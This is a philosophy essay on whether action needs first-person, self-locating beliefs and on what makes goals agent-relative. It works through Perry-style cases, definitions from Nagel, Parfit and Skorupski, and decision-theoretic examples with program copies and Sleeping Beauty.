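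They also reject the first premise. Alex picks up a glass because she wants water and believes that there is water in it. Somebody else with the same belief and desire might not pick it up, because she is tied to a chair or believes that lifting the glass would cause everyone on earth to be tortured. We assume that conditions were normal for Alex rather than conclude that she must have had a belief about torture. They think that we can equally assume that François wasn't confused about who he was. Magidor also notes that two people with the same beliefs may act differently because of "hard-wired, physiological constraints".

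Bermúdez asks why I would go to collect a raffle prize if it had never occurred to me that I might have won. Cappelen and Dever say that we aren't built to consider, without special prompting, whether the arms and legs we see are our own. This is plausible for François's legs, which are already connected to his brain, but not for the raffle, since nothing in my body connects me to the winning ticket. I have to find out that the ticket is mine before I have any reason to collect the prize.

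Cappelen and Dever can grant this about raffles, because they need only one action that works differently, and Herman's remains their best candidate. But a neighbour watching through a window across the street could have all the attitudes cited in the explanation of Herman's action. Herman is the one who closes the door because he is near it, and the explanation leaves out how being near it affects what he does.

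### Prosser's regress

Prosser (2015), in *Why Are Indexicals Essential?*, defends a more limited claim than line 1, namely that a first-person mental state is essential for a class of actions that humans commonly perform. He allows that a godlike creature outside space, and perhaps outside time, might be able to act just by imagining the world to be a certain way. He thinks the state matters because of how it represents the relation between an agent and her surroundings, and he agrees with Millikan that it doesn't have to be indexical.

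Prosser imagines Smith and Jones facing each other, both wanting to raise Smith's arm. Smith can simply raise it, but Jones has to reach across and lift it, because they are related to Smith in different ways. Both may know this about each other, and Jones, like Smith, can know that Smith can raise Smith's arm at will.

A regress begins when we try to equip Smith with knowledge that doesn't involve the first person. Suppose we start with the fact that Smith can raise Smith's arm at will. He can use this fact only if it bears on him in a way that it doesn't bear on Jones. If we add that Smith is related to Smith in a way that Jones is not, Jones could know that fact too, and the same problem arises. Prosser notes that Lewis's two gods already know every fact of this form, and he finds it plausible that they lack something they would need in order to act.

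The regress stops only if Smith is aware of one of these relations in a way that nobody else could be, and doesn't first have to identify the person who stands in it. Prosser calls this feature *first-person redundancy*. For example, when Smith sees that a cup is within reach, he doesn't have to work out whose reach it is within.

Cappelen and Dever can agree that the regress has to stop, and say that Smith's nervous system stops it. Smith intends that Smith's arm go up, and his nerves run to Smith's arm. Prosser considers the suggestion that our relations to our surroundings affect what we do only at this lower level. He also uses a very undemanding notion of belief, on which someone believes something if supposing that he believes it helps to explain his behavior. On this notion, it is hard to say whether Smith's nervous system has replaced a first-person belief or has given him one.

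### From belief to machinery

With an inventory, the rescue robot can do the right thing without the belief "I am at station A". The robot has restarted and doesn't know which station it is in. Opening the door at station A saves ten people, and opening the door at station B causes two deaths, so the robot intends that the door at A be open and that the door at B stay shut. If its inventory contains "the door at A opens", this matches its intention and it opens the door. If its inventory contains "the door at B opens" instead, it finds no match and leaves the door shut.

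But something has to put the right entry in the inventory. If the robot can never leave station A, its builders only have to do this once. If it could wake up in either station, something has to detect where it is and update the entry. If the entry is wrong, the robot will cause two deaths or fail to save ten people. The entry should change with the robot's location, can be mistaken, can be corrected by a sign on the wall, and determines what the robot does. We wanted a self-locating belief because it has these features.

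Cappelen and Dever could say that the inventory is whatever the robot is able to do, rather than a list of entries. A robot in station A can open the door at A even if nothing in it registers this. But then we need to know how the robot notices a match, since Torre's Susan has an ability that she never notices. A helpful god could notice the match for the robot, but would then have to keep track of where the robot was.

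The model also has no obvious place for doubt. Whether the robot should open the door or look for a sign first depends on how confident it is that it is at station A. An inventory that either contains an act or omits it can't explain this, so we need degrees of belief about where the robot is.

So the inventory removes the need for a self-locating belief when the relevant relation is fixed, but only moves the information elsewhere when that relation can change. François's legs are always his, so the structure of his body can permanently determine whose legs will move. But he can stand beside different lakes, and a robot can start up in different stations, so something has to keep track of which lake or station it is.

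Cappelen and Dever's robot, Robbie, illustrates both possibilities. Robbie has a map of the world that includes him as one object among many, labelled "R". To put a book on a table, a program finds the book nearest to R, moves R to it and works R's arms. Cappelen and Dever say that Robbie in no sense knows which object he is. He doesn't need to find out, because his builders have connected the label to his motors. But he does need to keep track of where R is as he moves. We could call this information about R first-personal because of the way it guides him. Cappelen and Dever warn that if we count whatever leads to action as first-personal, the claim that action needs first-person thought becomes true by definition.

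### Whether "now" is different

The time is the clearest example of something that keeps changing. Morgan's *Temporal Indexicals Are Essential* (2019) argues that Bermúdez's argument fails for "I" but that a parallel argument succeeds for "now". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Morgan thought that Bermúdez had not ruled out Millikan's self-names. If Millikan explains her action with beliefs about @RM, her self-name, we can't easily imagine her having those beliefs while thinking that she isn't @RM, because that would amount to thinking that she isn't herself. Morgan found it implausible that any non-indexical element of thought could play the same role for "now".

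Millikan is the same person all her life, so a single inner name for herself can stay connected to her actions. An inner name for a time can't work this way, because no time stays present. If Perry's professor had an inner name for noon that made him get up for his meeting, he would get up whenever he thought about noon. A different name for each moment wouldn't help unless he could tell which one to use.

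Millikan recognises that the professor thinks about many different times, so she can't say that the context never changes. She argues instead that a thought can represent a time by occurring at that time. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, the time of the splash represents the time of the danger. She compares this to a full-size drawing of a cross-stitch pattern, in which one centimetre represents one centimetre. The drawing contains no indexical, and she thinks that the professor's "the meeting is now" doesn't either. On her view, if he has what seems to be the same thought an hour later, it is a different thought, just as a map becomes a different map when someone moves the dot for Chicago.

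This may show that the professor's thought isn't indexical. But he still has to have it at noon rather than at eleven, so he needs a state of mind that depends on what time he takes it to be. That is enough for a self-locating belief and enough to explain why he gets up when he does.

The case for "now" doesn't establish that every action needs such a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Morgan's argument is open to the same objection as Bermúdez's, because many things besides a missing belief can stop someone from acting. And if Cappelen and Dever's helpful god is possible, she could lift the professor out of his chair at noon because he wanted to be at the meeting. The case is therefore strong for agents who have to keep track of the time themselves, but weaker as a claim about all possible agents.

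### What follows for goals

If Cappelen and Dever are right about a single case, line 1 is false as a claim about all action. Suppose they are right that Herman closes the door without any first-person thought. Then his acting gives us no reason to think that his goal is partly about himself. This wouldn't show that most people's goals are agent-neutral. François's desire that François not be shot is impersonal in form, but if he cares about nobody else, he will behave much as an egoist would.

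If Morgan was right that only "now" is essential, that does little to help the argument against agent-neutral goals. Even if "now" did enter an agent's goal, it would make the goal relative to a time, not to a person. Two people who, at the same moment, wanted there to be less pain now would want the same outcome.

Even if the sceptics are wrong and every possible action requires a belief the agent would express with "I", that requirement is about beliefs and may not extend to goals. Al and Betty both want the bear to leave, and Ninan holds that desire fixed when he argues that Al's first-person belief explains what Al does. To conclude that Al's goal is agent-relative, we would have to show that the "I" in his belief also belongs in his goal, and that it would give him a different aim from Betty's.

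## What makes a goal agent-relative

A critic who showed that every goal has a first-person element would still have to defend line 3 of the argument, the claim that any such goal is agent-relative. Whether that claim is true depends on the definition of "agent-relative", and philosophers have offered several.

We can apply the definitions to one case. A boy called Tom is drowning in a lake, and Rosa wants him to survive. She wants this for its own sake. She sees that she is standing next to a lifebelt, so she throws it to him. Karl also wants Tom to survive, but he is on the far bank with nothing to throw, so he phones for help. Rosa's goal, that Tom survive, is impersonal, but she wouldn't have thrown the lifebelt without the self-locating belief that she was next to it.

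### Where the variable goes

The best-known definitions depend on where a variable for the agent appears in a principle. Compare these two:

1. For every x, x should promote p.
2. For every x, x should promote that x does A.

Both principles begin with "for every x, x should", because a principle about what to do has to apply to somebody. They differ in what x should promote. If p is Tom's survival, then under principle 1 Rosa and Karl should promote the same outcome. If A is rescuing Tom single-handed, then under principle 2 Rosa should aim for Rosa to rescue him and Karl should aim for Karl to rescue him, and at most one of them can succeed.

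In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel calls a reason agent-neutral if we can state it as a general principle that makes no essential reference to the person who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a phone call that would make a friend happy. My reason to call may come from the principle "for every x, if an act will make someone happy, x has reason to promote it". It is then incidental that she is my friend, and I would have just as much reason to call a stranger who would enjoy it as much. Or my reason may come from "for every x, if an act will make *x's friend* happy, x has reason to promote it". This condition refers to x, the person who has the reason, so the reason is agent-relative.

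Rosa's reason comes from the principle "for every x, if an act will help Tom survive, x has reason to promote it". The condition doesn't mention x, so her reason is agent-neutral. She uses her belief about the lifebelt to work out which act will help Tom, but that belief is not part of the principle.

Parfit's test gives the same result more directly. Rosa and Karl both want Tom to survive, so they have a common aim, although they do different things to achieve it.

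The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends a version of Nagel's definition that even opponents of moral principles could use. *Particularists*, such as Jonathan Dancy, think that a fact can be a reason in one situation and not in another. That something would give pleasure is often a reason to do it, but perhaps not if the pleasure is sadistic. The encyclopedia therefore builds an escape clause into its principles. One of them runs roughly like this:

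For every agent x and every act, if x's doing the act would bring about pleasure, that is a reason for x to do it, unless something else about the case explains why it isn't.

We get the egoist's principle by replacing "pleasure" with "x's pleasure". But the original principle already mentions x, because the reason is a fact about what *x's* doing the act would achieve. The encyclopedia calls this mention trivial, since nobody can have a reason to perform an act that only someone else could perform. It counts a reason as agent-relative only if x also appears non-trivially. The fact that Rosa's throwing the lifebelt would help Tom survive mentions Rosa only as the person who would throw it, so her reason is agent-neutral on this definition too.

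The definitions classify some prohibitions differently. One example is the principle that an act's being a violent assault is a reason not to do it. This is agent-neutral by the encyclopedia's definition, although the principle gives me no reason to prevent other people's assaults. It is agent-relative by Parfit's test, because it gives each person the aim that he *himself* not assault anyone. It is also agent-relative in Nagel's 1970 scheme, where every reason is a reason to promote something. To state the prohibition in that scheme, we have to write "assault by x", where x is the person who has the reason. Without x, we would get a reason to promote a reduction in assaults, whoever commits them.

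| What every x has reason to do | Nagel | Parfit | Stanford Encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Tom's survival | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Promote x's own pleasure | Relative | Relative | Relative |
| Promote x's being Tom's rescuer | Relative | Relative | Relative |
| Not commit assault | Relative | Relative | Neutral |

The rule in the last row restricts what people do without giving them an outcome to promote. A goal always has an outcome to promote, so we can apply Parfit's test to goals without first settling how to classify such rules.

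### The last chocolate

John Skorupski thinks we can draw the distinction without talking about promotion. Broome's *Skorupski on agent-neutrality* (1995) describes Skorupski's version, which covers reasons to *do* an act that is open to an agent x. Such a reason is agent-neutral if we can state the condition for having it without mentioning x.

Broome objects that Skorupski's definition counts egoistic reasons as agent-neutral. One possible reason for doing something is that it benefits whoever does it. This doesn't mention x, so Skorupski has to call it agent-neutral. But suppose there is one chocolate on the table and eating it would benefit whoever eats it. Each of us then has the same reason to eat it, and our aims conflict. Broome concludes that we should define agent-neutrality in terms of reasons to promote an event, as Nagel did. If the benefit to whoever eats the chocolate is then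 an agent-neutral reason, everyone has a reason to promote somebody's eating it, including people who won't get any, which no egoist would accept.

Buckland says in *Skorupski and Broome on the Agent-Neutral/Relative Dichotomy* that Skorupski replied that Broome's condition is ambiguous and that neither reading describes an egoist. On the first reading, the act benefits some particular person who does it. If it makes sense at all for me to treat that as a reason to do the act myself, I am being spiteful, as when I eat the last slice of a cake I dislike just to upset my sister. On the second reading, the act would benefit anyone who did it. An egoist will agree that this gives him a reason, but only because he infers that the act would benefit *him*. Skorupski notes in *Neutral versus Relative* that a utilitarian would accept the same principle without first checking whether she would benefit.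 He also complained that he didn't know what it was to promote an action.

Buckland traces the deadlock to an asymmetry in Nagel's 1970 scheme, which gave every agent-relative reason an agent-neutral counterpart. If I have a reason to drink the last beer at a party because it will benefit me, the counterpart is a reason for everyone to promote my drinking it. We can't restate this as a reason for everyone to drink the beer, because then we would all try to drink the same one. So Broome is right about counterparts. But some reasons are agent-neutral from the start, such as the reason to give to charity because it will increase total happiness, and we can state these as reasons to do something. Buckland thinks Skorupski's version is better overall, because it treats neutral and relative reasons in the same way.

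Buckland then proposes his own test: delete the reference to the agent and see whether anything is lost. "That this is x's child is a reason for x to care for it" stops making sense as a reason if we delete "x's", but "That this is x's lie is a reason for x not to tell it" still makes sense if we replace "x's lie" with "a lie". Buckland therefore counts the parent's reason as agent-relative and the reason not to lie as agent-neutral. In terms he takes from McNaughton and Rawling, the parent's reason is *object* agent-relative, because it depends on her relation to the child. A reason that is relative only because each of us is responsible for his own acts is *author* agent-relative, which Buckland doesn't think is genuine agent-relativity.

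Rosa's reason passes his test, since "that Rosa's throwing the belt would help Tom" loses nothing important if we delete her name. But Buckland's way of counting aims doesn't suit a discussion of goals. He says that two egoists share an aim because each aims to maximize his own utility. They share it only in that they would state it in the same words, and they would still fight over the chocolate.

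### Reasons that need an "I"

Perry's findings are a bigger problem for definitions based on how someone states or grasps a reason. Philip Pettit, for example, called a reason agent-relative if nobody can fully specify it without a pronoun that refers back to the person who has it, as in "that the action is in *his* interest".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this can make even an egoist's reasons agent-neutral. If reasons are facts, and there are no special indexical facts, then the fact that a beer now would make me happy is also the fact that a beer at 6:13 p.m. on January 17, 2005 would make a certain person happy. We can state that fact without pronouns.

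The definition could also go wrong in the opposite direction. If a full statement of Rosa's reason must include everything she needs to think in order to act, it must include "I am next to the lifebelt". Her reason would then be agent-relative, and so would anyone's reason in a case like Perry's. This is probably the best way to argue from Perry to line 3.

In *The Domain of Reasons* (2011), which Buckland quotes, Skorupski calls a reason relative if a person has to grasp it as a fact about *himself* or about the present in order to grasp it as a reason for him. He doesn't think this makes all reasons relative. If everyone ought to contribute to famine relief, I can know that I have a reason to contribute without knowing who I am or what time it is. Skorupski once counted the reason not to lie as agent-neutral, but later decided that it was relative, because to lie is to assert what one believes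 to be false, so one has to know something about one's own beliefs. Buckland answers that he can know it would be wrong to lie to his girlfriend about where he will be on Friday without believing any particular thing to be false.

We can treat Rosa's case like famine relief. She could know that there is reason to help Tom, and that it applies to her as much as to anyone, before she looked to see where she was. She needs the self-locating belief to find out that throwing the belt is a way for her to help him. So her reason can be neutral even under a definition based on what an agent has to grasp, as long as we distinguish grasping what is worth achieving from grasping how she can achieve it.

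### Whether every reason includes the agent

Rosa's reason to throw the lifebelt is still a reason *for Rosa*. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2008), in *Normative Reasons and the Agent-Neutral/Relative Dichotomy*, turned this observation into an argument that the distinction collapses:

1. Every reason is a reason for someone.
2. A reason is a reason for someone only if it somehow involves or refers to that person.
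3. So every reason refers to the person who has it, which makes it agent-relative.

Rønnow-Rasmussen takes reasons to be facts. "My daughter is drowning" states a fact about me, and it is easy to see why that fact gives me a reason. "Tom is drowning" does not state a fact about Rosa, so he asks what makes it a reason for *her*. He thinks that if nothing in the fact does, we cannot explain why she has this reason.

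One possible reply is that some reasons are not *for* anyone, just as some things may be good without being good for anyone. Rønnow-Rasmussen finds this incomprehensible, because a reason calls for action by someone who is able to act. Wlodek Rabinowicz suggested to him the case of an overcrowded boat that somebody, but nobody in particular, ought to leave. Rønnow-Rasmussen answers that a full statement of the fact would mention everyone in the boat, so the reason would still be agent-relative by his definition. He also doubts that it is a reason for action at all.

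Pettit accepts that an agent's deliberation must refer to her somewhere, since it has to move her to act, but he holds that with agent-neutral reasons only the minor premise does so. In Rosa's case, the major premise would be "there is reason to do whatever will help Tom survive", and the minor premise "I can help him by throwing this belt". Rønnow-Rasmussen objects that agent-relative reasons work the same way, because their major premises are also general and mention no specific agent. This is true, but a general premise can still contain a variable for the agent. "Everyone has reason to save *his own* children" names nobody but gives different parents different aims, whereas "everyone has reason to save children" gives them all the same aim.

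The second premise is the weakest part of the argument. As Rønnow-Rasmussen says, the fact that Tom is drowning can be a reason for Rosa only if something relates her to that fact. But this relation doesn't have to be part of the fact. Rosa may have a reason to act on Tom's danger because she can do something about it, even though his danger is not a fact about her. In *Normative Reasons Qua Facts and the Agent-Neutral/relative Dichotomy* (2017), Buckland defends a similar conclusion, that a state of affairs can count in favour of anyone and everyone performing an action.

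Rønnow-Rasmussen's other argument is that nobody has a reason to do what she can't do. If Rosa's reason must include the fact that she is able to throw the belt, then it includes Rosa. He thinks the most promising answer draws on Dancy's distinction between *favourers* and *enablers*. If I promise to do something, my promise favours doing it. The facts that I can do it and that nobody forced me to promise don't favour doing it, but they enable my promise to favour it. Similarly, Tom's danger favours throwing the belt, and Rosa's ability to throw it only enables his danger to favour her doing so.

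He has two doubts about this answer. First, there may be a *complete* reason, made up of all the relevant facts, each contributing equally. Rosa's ability would then be as much a part of her reason as Tom's danger. Second, the distinction between favourers and enablers may reflect only what we choose to emphasize when we explain a reason. He ends by advising caution, and in Rønnow-Rasmussen (2012) he limits this advice to reasons understood as facts, as opposed to statements or principles.

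Even if he is right about complete reasons, this does little to support the argument against agent-neutral goals. Parfit had already noted that two people with a common aim may have reasons to do different things, because one can do what the other can't. In this sense even agent-neutral reasons are agent-relative, and he set the sense aside as irrelevant. If we use "agent-relative" this way, line 3 becomes trivially true and line 4, that no goal we act on is agent-neutral, becomes harmless. Utilitarians could accept that every reason includes a reference to the person who has it and still hold that everyone should aim at the same outcome. Lerm (2013) argues in *The agent-relative/agent-neutral distinction* that philosophers use the distinction in two senses, and that on a neo-Kantian view reasons can be relative in one and neutral in the other.

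### "Ought" in other people's mouths

Pettit also argued that, at least for people who reject consequentialism, agent-relative premises lead to agent-relative conclusions. These people already accept that a consideration such as "this would benefit my children" may be a reason only for me. They may also accept that moral judgements are *universalizable*, meaning that if I judge an act right for myself, I must judge it right for anyone in relevantly similar circumstances. If so, Pettit thinks they must treat the conclusion "I ought to do this" as relative too.

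Suppose two fathers each have a child in the lake and there is one lifebelt between them. Each thinks he ought to throw it to his own child. If he universalizes, he must agree that the other father ought to throw it to the other child. But he doesn't want this, and he might even try to prevent it. When he says the other father ought to do it, he is not recommending it from his own point of view.

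A defender of agent-relative morality can reply that the fathers still agree about what is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes agent-relativity from *appraiser-relativity*, the view that the truth of a moral judgement can vary with the person who makes it. The claim that each father has a reason to save his own child may be true no matter who makes it, even though the fathers want different outcomes.

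Pettit's argument does not extend to every "ought". The fathers' conclusions are agent-relative because their premises are. Rosa's premise, that Tom's survival matters, is agent-neutral. When she concludes "I ought to throw the belt", Karl can agree and also hope that she does it, so her conclusion does not put her in conflict with Karl even though it mentions her.

### Whether someone else would do

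A substitution test separates wanting p from wanting to be the one who brings p about. Karl's phone call might bring a boat that reaches Tom before Rosa can throw the lifebelt. If Rosa wants only that Tom survive, she will be as satisfied with this as with saving him herself, provided the two outcomes differ only in who saves him. If she wants to be his rescuer, she will prefer to save him herself.

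Rosa may prefer to save Tom herself only because she doubts that the boat will arrive in time, which would make her preference instrumental. In applying the test, she should therefore suppose that the boat is certain to reach him just as quickly. If she feels a little disappointed afterwards that nobody thanked her, that wouldn't show much unless she would have given something up to be the rescuer, for instance by asking the boat to wait. She may also have both goals, as people often do, in which case she would get most but not all of what she wanted if the boat saved Tom.

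A goal can pass the test and still be agent-relative. A man with a headache may not care who brings him an aspirin, although all he wants is for *his own* headache to stop. Tom's father may be just as happy if a stranger saves his son. His goal might be "that my son survive", which would give another father a different aim, or "that Tom survive", which Karl could share. To find out which goal he has, we would have to change what he believes about himself rather than who does the rescuing. Suppose he learns that Tom is another man's son and that his own son is in the water further out. If he now cares more about the boy further out, his goal was "that my son survive".

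A goal can be agent-relative in at least two ways. The would-be rescuer cares about who does something, so that goal is author-relative in Buckland's terms. The father cares about whom something happens to, so his goal is object-relative. Both goals are agent-relative by Parfit's test, whatever we say about reasons. Rosa's goal is neither author-relative nor object-relative if she would be content for the boat to save Tom and would want the same outcome if she learned that she was someone else.

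### First-person outcomes and neutral value

Some people fail the substitution test for moral reasons. Suppose the Mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Many people think you may not kill even then, which implies that your own killing matters to you in a way other people's killings don't. Philosophers call a rule against killing even to prevent more killings an *agent-centred constraint*, and usually assume that a consequentialist can accept one only by making value relative to agents.

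In *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, Howard argues that this assumption is false. He starts from a case in which Hans, Franz and Jens must each choose whether to kill in order to stop the other two from killing. Suppose that everyone should do what has the best outcome, that nobody may kill, and that more killing is always worse. We can then derive a contradiction:

1. Hans may not kill, so it is better that Franz and Jens kill than that Hans does.
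2. More killing is worse, so it is better that Hans kills than that Hans and Franz do.
3. Jens may not kill, so it is better that Hans and Franz kill than that Jens does.
4. More killing is worse, so it is better that Jens kills than that Franz and Jens do.

It follows that Franz and Jens's killing is better than itself. To avoid this contradiction, philosophers usually say that one outcome is better relative to Hans and another is better relative to Jens. Critics reply that this gives up the simple idea that made consequentialism attractive, which is that it is never wrong to do what is best.

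Howard instead changes what counts as an outcome. On some forms of consequentialism, the rightness of an act depends on what the agent expects, so one event can count as two outcomes if she thinks of it in two ways. He imagines that Lois Lane has enough battery for one call and doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman. She thinks Superman's arrival would be worth 10 and Clark's 1. She also thinks that whichever man she calls is 99 per cent likely to be the one who comes. Calling Superman's number therefore has an expected value of 9.91, against 1.09 for calling Clark's. So she should call Superman's number, even though the same man would answer either way.

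Similarly, Howard distinguishes the outcome Hans would describe as "I kill" from the outcome others would describe as "Hans kills". He assumes that only Hans can have the first-person thought. So Hans chooses between "I kill" and "Franz and Jens kill", and Jens chooses between his own "I kill" and "Hans and Franz kill". If every first-person killing is worse than any two killings by other people, all three should refuse to kill. This avoids the contradiction because each first-person killing is an option only for the person who would do it.

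Howard says the value in this theory is agent-neutral because a single ranking of outcomes applies to everyone. People differ only in which outcomes are available to them. He compares this to two friends at lunch who agree about which dishes are good but order differently because one has a menu of soups and the other a menu of sandwiches.

Howard holds that "I kill" and "Hans kills" can differ in value even if they describe the same event. Two paintings of one landscape can differ in beauty, and on his view an outcome is more like a painting than like a landscape. He concedes that it is odd for a killing to be worse when one thinks of it in the first person, but he argues that the oddity comes from constraints themselves, because any theory that forbids *you* to kill, even to prevent more killing, gives your own acts a special status. Even if one doubts that there are thoughts only Hans can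 have, Howard can get nearly all he needs from Perry's account, on which only Hans can believe that Hans is killing by being in the state he would express with "I am killing".

Howard's theory gives people different aims, even if it is neutral about value. Suppose that either Hans or Franz is going to kill someone. Hans will rank "Franz kills" above "I kill", and Franz will rank "Hans kills" above "I kill", so each will prefer that the other do it. Howard says that his theory is formally close to the theory with agent-relative value, because his varies the outcomes from person to person and the other varies the ranking. Both theories are agent-relative by Parfit's test.

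Howard gets this result only because he adds that a killing is *worse* when it is one's own. Without this addition, Hans could still think of an outcome as "I kill", but he would rank it exactly as he ranks "Franz kills". Rosa may think of the outcome she is aiming for as "I save Tom", but as long as she ranks it equally with "Karl saves Tom", the "I" gives her no aim that Karl lacks. Line 3 is therefore false as it stands. A goal that contains "I" is agent-relative only if the agent also ranks outcomes differently depending on which person in them she is.

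## Copies that share a goal

Rosa and Karl differ in character, memory and much else, so if they had clashed over who should save Tom, we couldn't have been sure that an "I" in their goals was the cause. Copies of a computer program let us remove the other differences. Suppose two copies each control a repair machine in a region where the wells have broken down, and there is only enough power for one machine. Copy 1 would repair six wells with the power, and copy 2, which has better tools, would repair nine. The copies have the same code and the same goal, and each knows which copy it is.

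| The goal both copies have | Copy 1 wants the power to go to | Copy 2 wants the power to go to |
|---|---|---|
| "Wells are repaired" | Copy 2 | Copy 2 |
| "Wells are repaired by copy 1" | Copy 1 | Copy 1 |
| "Wells are repaired by me" | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |

Suppose there is only enough power to run one of two copies, and copy 1 would repair six wells while copy 2 would repair nine. If their shared goal is that wells are repaired, copy 1 wants copy 2 to have the power, because more wells get repaired that way. If the goal is that copy 1 repairs wells, copy 2 is willing to go without power, even though three fewer wells get repaired. The copies conflict only when the goal contains "me", as in "wells are repaired by me", because each copy then wants the power for itself.

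So a goal can favour one individual without setting the agents who share it against each other. Copies 1 and 2 could also conflict without an indexical if copy 1 wanted copy 1 to repair wells and copy 2 wanted copy 2 to repair them, but then they would no longer have the same goal. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, makes this point with two nationalists from different countries who both believe "my country right or wrong". They can be identical as long as their preference contains the pronoun "my", but not if the name of each country replaces "my country".

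Copies with an impersonal goal can still disagree about what to do. If copy 1 mistakenly thought that copy 2's drill was broken, it would want the power for itself, but it would change its mind once it saw the drill working. If instead each copy wants to be the one that repairs the wells, no information about the drill will make them agree.

### Copies that don't know which they are

Suppose that both copies want wells to be repaired, no matter by whom, but they have just restarted and neither knows which copy it is. Each still knows every impersonal fact about both copies, including that copy 2 would repair nine wells. Without communicating, each must either take the power or yield it. If both take it, the supply fails, and if both yield it, nobody uses it, so either way they repair nothing.

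Because the copies run the same code on the same input, they will make the same choice unless each has its own source of randomness. Let q be the probability that each of them takes the power. The probability that copy 1 takes it and copy 2 yields is q(1 − q), and they then repair six wells. The reverse is equally probable, and they then repair nine. The expected number of wells is therefore:

6q(1 − q) + 9q(1 − q) = 15q(1 − q)

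This is highest when q is one half, which gives 3.75 wells. If each copy knew its number, copy 1 would yield, copy 2 would take the power, and they would repair nine.

The copies lose 5.25 wells on average solely because they lack a self-locating belief. Their goals agree completely and, like Lewis's gods, they know every impersonal fact.

The earlier formula, which puts credences on individuals and values on worlds, gives the same result. A copy that thinks it is equally likely to be either one values taking the power at ½ × 6(1 − q) + ½ × 9(1 − q), or 7.5(1 − q). It values yielding at 7.5q, because the other copy then repairs wells if it takes the power. When q is one half, both acts are worth 3.75 wells, so neither copy can do better by changing only its own choice.

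If each copy instead wanted to repair wells *itself*, yielding would be worth nothing to it, and taking the power would be worth 7.5(1 − q). Taking it would be better unless the other copy was certain to take it too. If both copies reasoned this way, each treating the other's choice as fixed, both would take the power and repair nothing. Ignorance reduces the expected total from nine to 3.75 when the goal is impersonal, and an indexical goal can then reduce it to zero.

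### One policy for every copy

An agent could also ask what *all* of its copies should do, instead of guessing which one it is and choosing for that one alone. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed a theory of this kind, later known as *updateless decision theory*. It describes a program that has access to its own code and receives an input containing all its memories and sensory data. The program models the universe as a larger program that runs it, perhaps in many places. It finds every place where it runs on that input and picks the output with the best overall results.

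In this theory, the program's preferences are about how the larger program runs. It can prefer histories in which copy 1 repairs wells, but it has no separate preference about which copy it is. The theory therefore assumes that the program's goal is impersonal.

Wei Dai later noticed that his first version could fail to coordinate with itself. This can happen in the wells example if each copy now receives its number as input. Copy 1 considers only what the program should do on input 1, and the answer depends on what the program does on input 2. Copy 1 should take the power if it expects the program to yield on input 2, and copy 2 should yield if it expects the program to take the power on input 1. Each choice is right given the other, but the copies repair six wells instead of nine.

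*Updateless Decision Theory*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, where Wei Dai published the idea, gives a similar example. An agent sees how a coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. With unlucky initial beliefs, an agent following the first version of the theory can choose $10 because it expects its counterpart in the other outcome to do the same.

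The revised version chooses a whole *policy*, which is a rule that assigns an action to every possible input. There are four simple policies for the two copies:

| On input 1 | On input 2 | Wells repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Take | Take | 0 |
| Take | Yield | 6 |
| Yield | Take | 9 |
| Yield | Yield | 0 |

The program compares the rows, picks the one with nine wells, and takes the action that row lists for its input. Copy 1 therefore yields without guessing what copy 2 will do.

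But if the copies don't receive their numbers, choosing a policy doesn't recover the lost wells. Both copies have the same input, so any policy gives them the same probability of taking the power, and 3.75 wells is still the most they can expect.

A little self-locating information would help the copies coordinate. Suppose one copy wakes in a red room and the other in a blue room, but they don't know which copy is in which. They could follow the policy "take in the red room, yield in the blue". Exactly one of them would then take the power, and they could expect to repair 7.5 wells, the average of six and nine. If they also learned that copy 2 was in the blue room, they could reverse the policy and repair all nine. So of the 5.25 wells they lost without this information, they lost 3.75 because they couldn't tell themselves apart and 1.5 because they didn't know which of them had the better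 tools.

The word "updateless" refers to a more controversial part of the theory. Normally, when we observe something, we rule out the worlds in which we would not have observed it. Wei Dai's program never does this explicitly. In his main example, a being called Omega flips a coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the program for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the program $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the program would have paid on heads. A program that is willing to pay does better on average, so according to the theory it should pay even after it has seen heads. Many people would object that it is then paying for a prize it can no longer win. Someone can accept this objection and still choose one policy for both repair machines, because both machines and the wells they repair actually exist.

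A policy chosen in advance also works only if the copies still follow it once they learn which copy they are. A comment on Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* describes an egoist who is about to be copied. One of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist expects to become both copies, so it wants the one choosing to pick the two units. But that copy will also be an egoist and will take the one unit for itself. The original egoist would therefore want to change its values before being copied.

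If the two repair machines want wells to be repaired, no matter by whom, copy 1 has no reason to abandon the policy when it learns its number. If each wants to repair wells itself, copy 1 will want to abandon the policy as soon as it reads "1". Wei Dai suggests that a selfish agent could avoid this reversal if its values contained a fixed and detailed description of the agent to be favoured. Here, "repaired by me" would become something like "repaired by copy 1". If both copies inherited that description, both would want copy 1 to do the repairs. The agent would still favour one individual, but its goal would no longer be indexical.

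### What Sleeping Beauty will pay

Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory* applies similar reasoning to a puzzle about someone who doesn't know what day it is. Sleeping Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget it, and wake her again on Tuesday. In another version, the toss determines whether they create one copy of her or two, in identical rooms. *Halfers* think she should give heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes, and *thirders* think she should give it 1/3.

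Armstrong leaves this open and asks what Beauty should do, given the ordinary probability of the coin toss and what she cares about. Every time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and she has to decide the most she would pay for it.

He begins with a *non-indexical* Beauty, who is devoted to a cause and will spend any winnings on it. She thinks about the purchase on Sunday. If the coupon costs £x and the coin lands tails, she will buy it twice and gain 2(1 − x). If it lands heads, she will buy it once and lose x. Her expected gain is:

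½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2

This is positive if x is less than 2/3, so on Sunday she wants to buy at any price below about 67 pence. Armstrong assumes that an agent can commit herself to a later decision if she will remember the commitment and have the same preferences. She still has the same goal when she wakes, so she buys at any price below that threshold.

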